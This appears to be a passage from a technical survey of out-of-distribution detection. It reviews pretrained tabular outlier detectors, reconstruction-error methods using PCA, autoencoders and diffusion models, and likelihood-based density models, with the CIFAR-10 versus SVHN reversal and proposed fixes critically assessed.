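Fu and Fan propose UniOD, a single network that detects outliers in any table of numbers without retraining. Different tables have different columns, so UniOD first computes how similar the rows are, using Gaussian kernels with several bandwidths, and converts these similarities into a fixed number of features for each row. A graph neural network, which passes information between similar rows, then classifies each row as an outlier or not. Fu and Fan trained UniOD on one group of 15 labelled datasets and tested it on the other, then swapped the groups.

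UniOD had the highest average AUROC on both groups, at 0.789 and 0.785, but the k-th-neighbour distance was only 0.029 behind on the first group and practically tied on the second. UniOD did better than the k-th-neighbour distance on only seven of the first group's 15 datasets, and about three-quarters of its lead there came from one dataset of handwritten digits.

*From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents OutFormer, a transformer trained on synthetic tables with labelled outliers. For a new task, it takes the in-distribution data and the test points as input and labels the test points in one pass, with no further training or tuning. Its predecessor, FoMo-0D, was trained only on mixtures of Gaussians. OutFormer adds tables generated from networks of cause and effect and from copulas, which specify how variables depend on one another. Simply mixing these sources lowered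 the AUROC on ADBench from 0.920 to 0.898, but training on tasks of suitable difficulty at each stage raised it to 0.926.

With further improvements, OutFormer had the best average rank of 12 detectors on ADBench, at 4.0, compared with 5.1 for the k-th-neighbour distance and 8.5 for the isolation forest. The paper describes OutFormer's lead over all the other detectors as significant, but its tests give p-values of 0.06 against the k-th-neighbour distance and 0.12 against TabPFN-OD, another pretrained detector. Those two leads are not significant at the usual 5% level, but the leads over the isolation forest and most of the other detectors are.

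ADBench may also be an easy test for these methods. In *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026), largely the same researchers argue that most of ADBench's outliers are global and resemble Gaussian noise. FoMo-0D was trained on outliers of this kind. One version of a leading detector based on diffusion models ranks points in exactly the same order as their average squared distance to their nearest neighbours. This would explain why such different methods score alike. Nearly half of ADBench's datasets also have fewer than 20 features, which favours methods that struggle in high dimensions.

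MacrOData contains 2,446 datasets with more varied outliers, and some test labels are hidden to make comparisons fairer. It is a tougher test, but most of its creators also developed OutFormer, so a good OutFormer result on it would not be fully independent.

*TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026) introduces another pretrained detector and tests it on 38 ADBench datasets with at most 50 features each. Network features for images usually have far more dimensions, so success on these datasets would be weak evidence that the detector can flag OOD images. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares pretrained models for tables, including TabICLv2 and Orion-MSP, with older methods. The pretrained models generally did better, and their advantage grew with the number of labelled anomalies. But they all had at least one labelled anomaly to learn from, so the comparison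 doesn't show how well pretrained detectors work without any.

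## Reconstruction error from principal components and autoencoders

Reconstruction methods score an input by how badly a model rebuilds it. They assume that in-distribution data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Faces, for example, vary in pose, lighting and features, but most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a face. A model that can only produce images on that surface should rebuild an OOD image badly.

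### The residual from principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses a flat surface. It keeps the k directions in which the training data vary most and discards the others. If μ is the mean of the training data and the columns of V are the kept directions, the reconstruction of x is

x̂ = μ + VVᵀ(x − μ),

and the score is the squared length of the residual, the part that PCA discarded:

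‖x − x̂‖² = l²ₖ₊₁ + ... + l²_d.

Here lᵢ is the distance from μ to x along direction i, as in the Mahalanobis distance, and the directions are sorted from most to least variance. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the PCA residual does not include distances along the kept directions.

In the earlier example of two correlated pixels, the variance was 1.9 along the diagonal where both pixels rise together and 0.1 along the other diagonal. If PCA keeps only the first diagonal, in-distribution points have an average squared residual of 0.1. The strange point (2, −2) has a squared residual of 8, so it is easy to flag. The ordinary point (2, 2) has a residual of zero, but so does (100, 100), even though its squared Mahalanobis distance is more than 10,000.

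Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that there are always points with zero residual arbitrarily far from every training point. One can reach them by starting at the edge of the training data and moving outwards along the surface. Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be from the training data, but even an image within that limit may look unlike anything in the training set.

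Reconstruction error also misses anomalies near the mean of the data, because PCA reconstructs the mean exactly. In photographs, the discarded directions mostly describe fine detail, which a uniformly grey image lacks. PCA therefore reconstructs the grey image almost perfectly but loses some texture from nearly every real photograph, so the grey image scores as more normal than the training data.

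### Autoencoders and the bottleneck

An autoencoder can learn a curved surface. Its encoder network turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and its decoder network turns the code back into an image. Training minimises the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. If both networks are linear, the best solution uses the same surface as PCA.

The width of an autoencoder's bottleneck, the narrow layer that holds the code, is hard to choose. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) explains that an autoencoder rebuilds even in-distribution images badly if the bottleneck is too narrow, but can copy any image, including OOD ones, if it is too wide. *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022) examined this effect in 19 autoencoders trained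 on MNIST. Autoencoders with short codes turned OOD images into MNIST-like digits, which leaves a large error, while those with long enough codes produced characters that did not look like MNIST digits.

*Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021) reports that autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10 had learned to copy their inputs, and that they reconstructed SVHN's house numbers closely. Sparsity and regularisation, two common ways to restrict a network, did not prevent this.

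An autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck can still reconstruct out-of-distribution inputs well. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7 with a code of two numbers, then searched the possible codes for out-of-distribution images that it rebuilt with low error. They found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. An autoencoder trained on 0 and 1 rebuilt a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, against a training minimum of 1.61.

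The cause depends partly on the activation functions. With ReLUs, once an input is far from the training data, moving further out may not switch any of them on or off. If so, the network becomes linear and its surface continues in a straight line, as in PCA. Sigmoids level off, which limits this problem, but Bouman and Heskes still found a region of low error between two clusters of training points.

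These failures did not appear in every MNIST experiment. They depended on the digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes came and went during training. The images came from a deliberate search, so it is unclear how often similar ones would arise by accident. Bouman and Heskes recommend running such a search before relying on an autoencoder, since good results on normal data cannot reveal the problem.

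### Simple images have low errors

Reconstruction error can fail on ordinary image sets, without any search for difficult inputs. Graham and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.032 with SVHN as the OOD set, which is an almost complete reversal of the correct ranking. An autoencoder trained on CelebA's faces had an AUROC of 0.027 on SVHN.

Training on SVHN instead gave an AUROC of 0.994 on CIFAR-10. This asymmetry suggests that the error mostly measures how complicated an image is. House numbers often have plain backgrounds and little texture, so they are easy to reconstruct whatever the training set. Density models have a similar bias towards simple images. Reversing the score would improve detection in the first two cases but make it fail in the third.

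*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) reports more examples. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.870 on photographs of living rooms but 0.078 on photographs of towers from the same collection, perhaps because towers often stand against a plain sky. An autoencoder trained on TinyImageNet had an AUROC of 0.149 on CelebA, 0.955 on random noise and 0.704 on noise that the researchers had smoothed more heavily. The lower AUROC on smoother noise again fits the explanation that simpler images have lower errors.

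### Penalties for unusual codes

One fix is to check an input's code as well as its reconstruction error. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) describes an autoencoder trained on zeros that reconstructed some other digits more accurately than it did about half of new zeros. The paper proposes a score that adds the Mahalanobis distance between the image's code and the training codes to the reconstruction error. In the two-pixel example, this score would flag the point (100, 100), which lies on the surface but far from the data.

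The added distance cannot help if a simple image has an ordinary code. In tests by Graham and colleagues, it raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.949 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, but only from 0.032 to 0.045 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

Osada and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a normalizing flow, a network f that converts an image into a code with the same number of dimensions, d, and can run backwards. Training makes the codes z = f(x) of in-distribution images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian, so most of them lie in a thin shell at distance √d from the centre. A flow has no bottleneck and should rebuild every image exactly, but rounding errors leave a small difference. Osada and colleagues argue that these errors are larger for images that lie off the surface of in-distribution data or have codes outside the shell.

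They then enlarge the error for codes outside the shell. Before running the network backwards, they move the code towards the shell by a distance of

λ · ((‖z‖ − √d)/√d)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4 and they used λ = 50. A code of length 56.4 moves by only 0.016, but one of length 63.9, the median for one set of adversarial images, moves by about 1.2. The score is the distance between the original image and the image rebuilt from the moved code.

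This raised the AUROC on the tower photographs to 0.959. For TinyImageNet against CelebA, the flow's reconstruction error alone reached 0.467 and the penalised version 0.956. But measuring how far the code's length was from √d gave 0.975, so the reconstruction added nothing on that pair. The reconstruction error was more useful on one type of adversarial image, where it reached 0.924 and the code's length was almost uninformative, at 0.519. Osada and colleagues did not include SVHN among their OOD sets, so they did not test whether the method solves the best-known failure.

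### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Given a noisy version of a new input, it produces an estimate of the clean image, which can then serve as the reconstruction. The noisy version at level t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise and aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. With little noise, the model can almost copy the input. With a lot, it has to invent most of the picture from what it learned in training. The noise therefore acts as a bottleneck, but one that the user can adjust without retraining.

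Graham and colleagues avoid choosing a single level by rebuilding each image from 100 levels. They measure each reconstruction's error in two ways, by comparing its pixels with the original's and by comparing the features that a trained image classifier computes for each. They express all 200 errors in standard deviations from the in-distribution mean and average them. The table shows their AUROCs from 2022. The single-level version adapts an earlier method and uses only the pixel error.

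| Training set | OOD set | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with Mahalanobis distance | Diffusion, one noise level | Diffusion, 100 noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.750 | 0.949 | 0.918 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.378 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.602 | 0.685 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.421 | 0.642 | 0.802 | 0.990 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.027 | 0.096 | 0.673 | 1.000 |
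| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.904 | 0.990 |

The method no longer failed on SVHN when it used 100 levels and both errors, but a model trained on CIFAR-10 still had difficulty detecting CelebA. The method also detected changes in layout poorly. When trained on SVHN, it had an AUROC of only 0.616 on mirrored house numbers, even though mirrored digits should be very rare in street photographs.

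### Why denoising can still fail

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show that even a perfect denoiser can have lower error on OOD images than on in-distribution images, which makes the OOD images look more normal. They split the denoiser's average squared error on OOD images into two parts: the error of the best possible denoiser for those images, and a penalty for using a denoiser trained on different data. If the OOD images are easy enough to denoise, the sum can still be lower than the error on in-distribution images. With CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as training sets and SVHN as the OOD set, the penalty offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage SVHN images had from being easier to denoise.

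The grey image is again the extreme case. Suppose the data come from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the noise added to each coordinate has variance 1. The best denoiser then halves the noisy input, and its expected squared error on an image x is ‖x‖²/4 + 768. Across in-distribution samples, this expected error averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of about 20. The grey image, at the centre of the distribution, has an expected error of 768, the lowest possible.

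OOD inputs that fall between clusters can also go undetected. Suppose every in-distribution input is either −1 or 1, and the OOD input is 0. With noise of standard deviation 3, the noisy input reveals little about the original value, so the denoiser's estimates stay near 0. Its average squared error is about 0.9 for the in-distribution inputs and 0.09 for the OOD input. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, the denoiser nearly always identifies −1 or 1 correctly, and the error for 0 rises to about 0.77. A noise level that works well here may work poorly in other cases.

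In the same example, the OOD input sits where a small nudge most affects whether the denoiser's output is closer to −1 or 1. DUO uses this sensitivity as a second score. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, measures how much the features in a middle layer change, and adds up the change along the three strongest directions. It combines this score with the reconstruction error. To choose the layer and the weights, it uses rotated and flipped in-distribution images instead of OOD images.

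The next table compares the AUROCs of DUO, its two parts and two other diffusion methods. EigenScore, another method from 2026, measures the denoiser's uncertainty about the clean image. The averages cover all 12 pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA.

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error alone | 0.148 | 0.601 | 0.697 | 0.704 |
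| Sensitivity alone | 0.988 | 0.861 | 0.501 | 0.856 |
| Graham and colleagues | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.496 | 0.817 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.427 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.544 | 0.897 |

The reconstruction error in the first row is a plain pixel error at a few fairly low noise levels. Its failure on SVHN suggests that Graham and colleagues succeeded because they used a wider range of noise levels and compared features, not because of diffusion alone. Their method also failed on a harder pair of datasets. With a model trained on 64×64 ImageNet images, its AUROC on SVHN was 0.208, compared with 0.952 for DUO.

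DUO has the highest average in the comparison, but Javid and colleagues were testing their own method, with 500 in-distribution and 500 OOD images per dataset pair. DUO was close to chance on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where the reconstruction error alone did much better. Choosing the layer and noise levels with images from one additional OOD set, rather than without OOD images, raised DUO's average to 0.920.

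### Residual maps in medical imaging

In medical imaging, the aim is often to show where an anomaly is. A model trained on healthy brain scans should replace a lesion with healthy-looking tissue, so subtracting the reconstruction from the scan should leave the lesion visible. *Transformer based Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (2022) gives the residual map as

r = m ⊙ (x − x̂),

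where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel and the mask m is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside. Like PatchCore's map of distances, this requires no examples of the defect in training.

The bottleneck poses the same problem when reconstruction error is mapped pixel by pixel. A model that reconstructs its input too well also reproduces the lesion, which is then missing from the error map. If the model reconstructs too little detail, it blurs healthy folds and edges, and these show up as false lesions. In a diffusion model, enough noise to erase a large lesion may also erase the details that distinguish one patient's healthy brain from another's.

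Reconstruction-error maps can need a lot of cleaning. *Guided Reconstruction with Conditioned Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, a 2023 paper on brain MRI, smooths the map with a median filter over blocks of 5 by 5 by 5 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). It then trims the edge of the brain mask three times, because sharp edges there are often poorly reconstructed. After thresholding, it deletes any region smaller than seven voxels. These steps remove false alarms, but they could also remove a very small lesion or one at the brain's surface.

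*Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (2020) compared many autoencoders using the same basic architecture and image resolution. None could perfectly restore a healthy version of a diseased scan. The difference between the errors on normal and abnormal tissue was the best indicator of a useful error map, so a more accurate reconstruction may not be better if it also preserves the lesion.

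Some lesions are much brighter than healthy tissue on certain types of MRI scan, so a brightness threshold on the original scan could find them without any reconstruction. Unless a residual map is more accurate than that threshold, its accuracy is only weak evidence of how well the model has learned healthy anatomy.

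## Likelihood from density models, tested on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

In 1994, Christopher Bishop described a simple way to detect unusual inputs by fitting a density to the training data and flagging every input whose density falls below a threshold. This rule long seemed impractical for images because nobody could estimate their density well enough. Neural networks have made these estimates much better, but the rule still fails on some pairs of image datasets that look easy to tell apart.

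### Kernel density estimation

The classical estimate places a small Gaussian bump on each of the n training points and averages them:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ (2πγ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2γ²),

where γ is the bandwidth, or width of the bumps. With training points at 1, 2 and 6 and γ = 1, the estimated density is 0.21 at 2, 0.13 at 6 and 0.04 at 4. A threshold of 0.1 would flag an input of 4, even though it lies between the training points.

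Wide bumps blur the true density, adding a squared error proportional to γ⁴, while narrow bumps make the estimate depend on only a few points, adding a variance proportional to 1/(nγ^d). The total error is smallest when γ is proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), and for a smooth density the mean squared error then shrinks roughly as n^(−4/(4+d)).

Halving the error of a density estimate takes 2.4 times as much data in one dimension, 11 times as much in ten, and about 3 × 10²³¹ times as much in 3,072. No image collection could be large enough to estimate the density of raw pixels this way without further assumptions.

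### Networks that assign a density to an image

Neural density models replace the assumption of smoothness with assumptions built into the network. For a normalizing flow f, the invertible network that Osada and colleagues used to turn images into Gaussian codes, the change-of-variables formula gives the exact density that the model assigns to an image x:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

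Here p_Z is the standard Gaussian density of the codes, and the determinant measures how much f stretches volumes around x. For example, in one dimension, f(x) = 2x stretches every interval by a factor of 2. The density at x is then twice the Gaussian density at 2x, because the data are half as spread out as the codes.

The determinant is slow to compute for an arbitrary network with 3,072 inputs. Flows such as RealNVP and Glow therefore consist of coupling layers, each of which leaves one part of the image, x_a, unchanged and transforms the rest, x_b:

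y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a)).

A neural network computes the shifts t and the log-scales s from x_a. The log-determinant of the layer is the sum of the log-scales. Continuous flows replace the stack of layers with a gradual motion, in which a network gives the velocity of every point at every moment. Following the motion backwards turns an image into noise, and the likelihood depends on how much the motion expands or compresses the space.

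Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN, predict the pixel values one at a time, each from the values before it. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of these values:

log p(x) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁).

A variational autoencoder (VAE) treats each image as the product of a random code z. The likelihood is an average over all possible codes, which is infeasible to compute, so training maximises a lower bound:

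log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The encoder outputs q(z | x), a distribution over likely codes for the image. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the KL divergence keeps the codes close to their assumed distribution p(z).

Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The figure is roughly the number of bits per pixel value that an ideal compressor based on the model would use to store the image. A model that treated all 256 possible values as equally likely would score 8 bits per dimension.

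### The reversal

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles and tested it on SVHN's house numbers. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, while SVHN images averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 dimensions, this makes the average log-density of SVHN images about 3,300 bits higher. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so the gap was not caused by a few extreme images. Bishop's rule would therefore flag CIFAR-10 images before SVHN images.

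A PixelCNN and a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. Glow models gave MNIST a higher likelihood than FashionMNIST when trained on FashionMNIST, and SVHN a higher likelihood than CelebA when trained on CelebA. The reversal held throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. However, a Glow trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood.

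The grey image from the earlier Gaussian example, with every pixel value set to 128, had an even higher likelihood than the house numbers. It needed only 0.59 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

These models still generate images that resemble the training data. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) call this a two-pronged paradox in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, because the models never generate the OOD images they give such high likelihoods to. A flow they trained on FashionMNIST assigned higher likelihoods to MNIST digits than to its own samples.

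The problem persists in newer models. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, repeated the experiment with continuous flows. Using low likelihood to flag OOD images, a model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.105 on SVHN, while a model trained on SVHN had an AUROC of 0.980 on CIFAR-10. When they pooled the two test sets, the 150 images to which the CIFAR-10 model assigned the lowest likelihoods all came from CIFAR-10.

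As with reconstruction error, reversing the score would only make the test fail on other pairs of datasets. It also wouldn't help with CelebA, where the CIFAR-10 model's AUROC was 0.496, which is near chance.

### Pixel variance and simplicity

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the reversal to the smaller variance of SVHN's pixel values. For example, if the model is a standard Gaussian and the OOD data have the same mean but a variance of 0.25 in each coordinate, the OOD points lie closer to the peak. Their log-density is then higher by (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375 nats per coordinate on average, or 1,152 nats over 3,072 coordinates.

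To apply this to trained models, they approximated the log-density by a quadratic around a shared mean. The OOD data's advantage is then about

½ trace[H(Σ_OOD − Σ_in)],

where H contains the second derivatives of the log-density at the mean and the two Σ are covariance matrices. If the log-density curves downwards, data with less variance have a higher likelihood. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar means, and SVHN's total pixel variance is about 18% lower. For flows that stretch space by the same factor at every image, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the network's weights. Nalisnick and colleagues trained such a flow, and the prediction was correct. Fading images towards grey also raised their likelihood, as the explanation implies.

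However, a difference of 18% seems too small to explain the size of the gap. If the pixel values were independent Gaussians with CIFAR-10's variances, SVHN's smaller variance would account for only about an eighth of a bit per dimension, while the actual gap is more than one bit. Pixels are strongly correlated, and a good model assigns low variance to fine detail, so smooth images presumably gain much more likelihood than their total variance suggests.

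Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured the simplicity of images by their file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood across 12 image sets was between −0.90 and −0.96. In another test, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose steadily until the image was a single colour.

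Compressed file size alone, with larger files counted as more unusual, had an AUROC of 0.077 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.083 for Glow's likelihood. On this pair, training Glow on CIFAR-10 added almost nothing to what a general-purpose compressor already measured.

Bomatter and colleagues' results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fit both explanations. The likelihood's AUROC was 0.19 for reduced contrast and 0.20 for Gaussian blur, so these corrupted images usually got a higher likelihood than the originals. The AUROC was 1.00 for Gaussian noise, which makes an image more complicated.

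A link between likelihood and file size is not very surprising, since −log₂ p(x) is the size in bits of x under ideal compression with the model. But this doesn't explain how a network trained only on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 can compress the house numbers in SVHN so well.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the cause in the coupling layers. A layer raises the likelihood by using large log-scales s, which increase the Jacobian determinant. But unless the shift t first cancels most of the pixel's value, large scales also push the code away from the centre of the Gaussian, which lowers the likelihood. Training therefore rewards the layer for predicting x_b from x_a.

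RealNVP often splits the image in a checkerboard pattern, so every pixel to be predicted has known neighbours. Copying the neighbours' colour predicts pixels well in a shirt, a face or a house number, and best in large plain areas. The layers of a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST also predicted the pixels of MNIST digits accurately.

Splitting the image into top and bottom halves did not prevent this. The first layer predicted the bottom half badly, but later layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the next layer could use it.

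Kirichenko and colleagues then made these shortcuts harder to use. In one version, information had to pass through three layers before it could help predict the part of the image it came from. In another, the network that computed s and t had a narrow bottleneck. Both changes gave FashionMNIST a higher likelihood than MNIST. For models trained on CelebA, both narrowed the gap, but SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA.

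These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the suspected cause reduced the effect. They cover only flows with coupling layers. The explanation probably extends to PixelCNN, which also predicts pixels from their neighbours, but it applies less directly to VAEs.

Kirichenko and colleagues showed that the flows could represent the difference between the datasets by explicitly training them to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN. Ordinary training does not reward this separation. For any bounded density and any finite set of OOD images, Kirichenko and colleagues construct a second density that matches the first on every training image but is as high as desired on the OOD images. The second density moves probability from elsewhere into tiny regions around the OOD images. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so which kind the model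 learns depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

### High density with almost no probability

The same construction suggests why a model might never generate images that it assigns a high likelihood. A very dense region can contain almost no probability if its volume is small enough, as at the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian.

Kamkari and colleagues explain this with a model of three-dimensional data. The in-distribution data form a thin sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third, while the OOD data form a thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. If the model draws from the thread with a small probability δ, the thread's peak density is about δσ/ε times the sheet's. With σ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 10⁻⁶, the thread's peak density is 1,000 times higher, but only one sample in a million comes from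 the thread.

For images, the ratio can be large without such extreme thinness. If the OOD data vary in k fewer directions than the training data, the ratio becomes δ(σ/ε)^k. With k = 100 and the same δ, the ratio is about 10²⁴ when σ is only twice ε.

This also explains why the reversal occurs only when the OOD images are simpler. If the OOD images varied in more directions than the training images, a high density would give them a large share of the probability, and the model would generate them. This argument does not explain why the density of a model trained on CIFAR-10 peaks at house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues rely on the work on local pixel correlations to explain that.

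They propose accepting an image only if its likelihood and local intrinsic dimension are both high. The local intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the image can vary under the model. They report that this matches or beats the best methods based on the same models. Bomatter and colleagues object that, for a flow, estimating this dimension requires the full matrix of derivatives, which takes too much compute to calculate for modern continuous flows.

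Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed the typical set as an explanation, while other researchers blamed errors in the estimated density.

### Would a perfect density be enough?

Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argue in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* that eliminating estimation errors would not be enough to make detection reliable. Density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data, which are partly arbitrary. For images, the coordinates depend on the camera's sensor and later processing. An invertible change of coordinates loses no information, but it raises the density where it squeezes points together and lowers it where it spreads them apart.

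Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. A rule that flags the 5% of the data with the lowest density flags every x below 0.22. If someone instead records the measurement as z = x⁴, the density of z is the old density divided by the derivative of x⁴, or 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²). This density is lowest for large x, so the same rule now flags every x above 0.97.

If they record z = x² instead, the density is 2x/2x = 1 everywhere, and the rule cannot rank the points. The density becomes uniform because x² is the cumulative distribution function of x. In several dimensions, transforming each coordinate by its conditional cumulative distribution function, given the previous coordinates, also makes the distribution uniform under mild conditions.

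Le Lan and Dinh also prove that changing just one coordinate can give the points almost any densities, including ones that reverse their ranking. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap an ordinary point with an unusual one while leaving the distribution unchanged. So even if a flow's codes are exactly Gaussian, unusual images may not have unusual codes.

From this they derive the principle that, with unlimited data, a detector's decision should not depend on the choice of coordinates. They compare detection with classification, where an invertible change to how an image is stored does not change the correct label.

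The analogy is incomplete because a classifier learns from labels, which carry over to the new coordinates, while a detector trained only on in-distribution data has no labels. Suppose the detector's result at each position depends only on the distribution, and a change of coordinates swaps points A and B while preserving that distribution. By the principle, A must keep its result when it moves to B's position. But the distribution hasn't changed, so the result at B's position must still be the one B had. A and B must therefore have the same result, and since this holds for any such pair, the detector has to flag everything or nothing.

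Taken literally, the principle is too strict to require of detectors that use only in-distribution data. It would also rule out nearest-neighbour distances, because stretching the coordinates unevenly can change which points are close. It makes more sense to treat the choice of coordinates as an assumption about which differences between inputs matter.

The argument also does not show that a perfect density would fail on SVHN. If the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at every image of a house number, it stays zero under any change of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere, and point out that even slight noise would make this true. But with only slight noise, the density at an image far from every possible CIFAR-10 image would be tiny, and only an extreme change of coordinates would make it look normal.

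### Likelihood ratios, compressed size and ensembles

One way to remove the dependence on coordinates is to compare two densities:

score(x) = log p_background(x) − log p(x).

A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. The user must choose the background distribution, which amounts to guessing where anomalies come from. Le Lan and Dinh note that Bishop interpreted his rule as such a ratio with a uniform background, so the original rule also relied on such a guess.

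Jie Ren and co-workers proposed a likelihood ratio for images in 2019. They suspected that backgrounds, such as the black pixels around a digit, dominate the likelihood. They trained a second model on randomly altered copies of the training images, so it would learn the background but not the content. The ratio of the two likelihoods then mainly reflects the content, but only if both models capture the background equally well. In the comparison by Serrà and colleagues, the method reached an AUROC of 0.912 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It needs a second model and two extra settings.

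Serrà and colleagues replaced the second model with a file compressor. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension, their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x).

This is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor implicitly assigns high probability to images that it compresses to short files. Suppose a model needs 3.5 bits per dimension for a typical training photograph and 2.4 for a house number, while the compressor needs 4.5 and 2.6. Subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives scores of −1.0 and −0.2, so the house number correctly counts as more unusual.

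With Glow and the FLIF compressor, the correction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. The choice of compressor made a large difference. With PNG, the AUROC was only 0.787. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF but 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing.

Serrà and colleagues also compared OOD images with the training images instead of held-out ones. In this comparison, even CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 0.618, so the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 probably overstates how well the method detects new classes.

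Another fix is to train several models from different random starting weights. Their likelihoods should be similar on familiar images and differ on unfamiliar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models, but the reversal remained. Hyunsun Choi and co-workers used a score called WAIC, the mean of the log-likelihoods across the models minus their variance, and reported an AUROC of 1.000 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

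Bomatter and colleagues used continuous flows to test the compressed-size correction, with PNG as the compressor, and WAIC, with five models. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Training set | OOD set | Likelihood alone | Compressed-size correction | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.332 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.450 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.745 |
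| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.736 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.609 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.449 |

The correction helped the CIFAR-10 model but made detection worse for all four pairs with the other training sets. The corrected CIFAR-10 model's AUROC of 0.782 on SVHN closely matches the earlier PNG result. Across the six pairs, the likelihood alone averaged an AUROC of 0.58, and both repairs averaged 0.55.

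The AUROC of 0.077 means that the CelebA model usually saved more bits relative to PNG on house numbers than on the faces it was trained on. The correction relies on a model's advantage over a general compressor being largest on its own training distribution. PNG may compress some kinds of images less efficiently than others, in which case the score partly measures how poorly PNG compresses an image.

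WAIC failed because the five models disagreed about as much on CIFAR-10 images as on SVHN images. Bomatter and colleagues suggest that continuous flows produce more consistent likelihoods than the Glow models in the original experiment. Models with the same architecture and training data can share a bias, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that an image is in-distribution.

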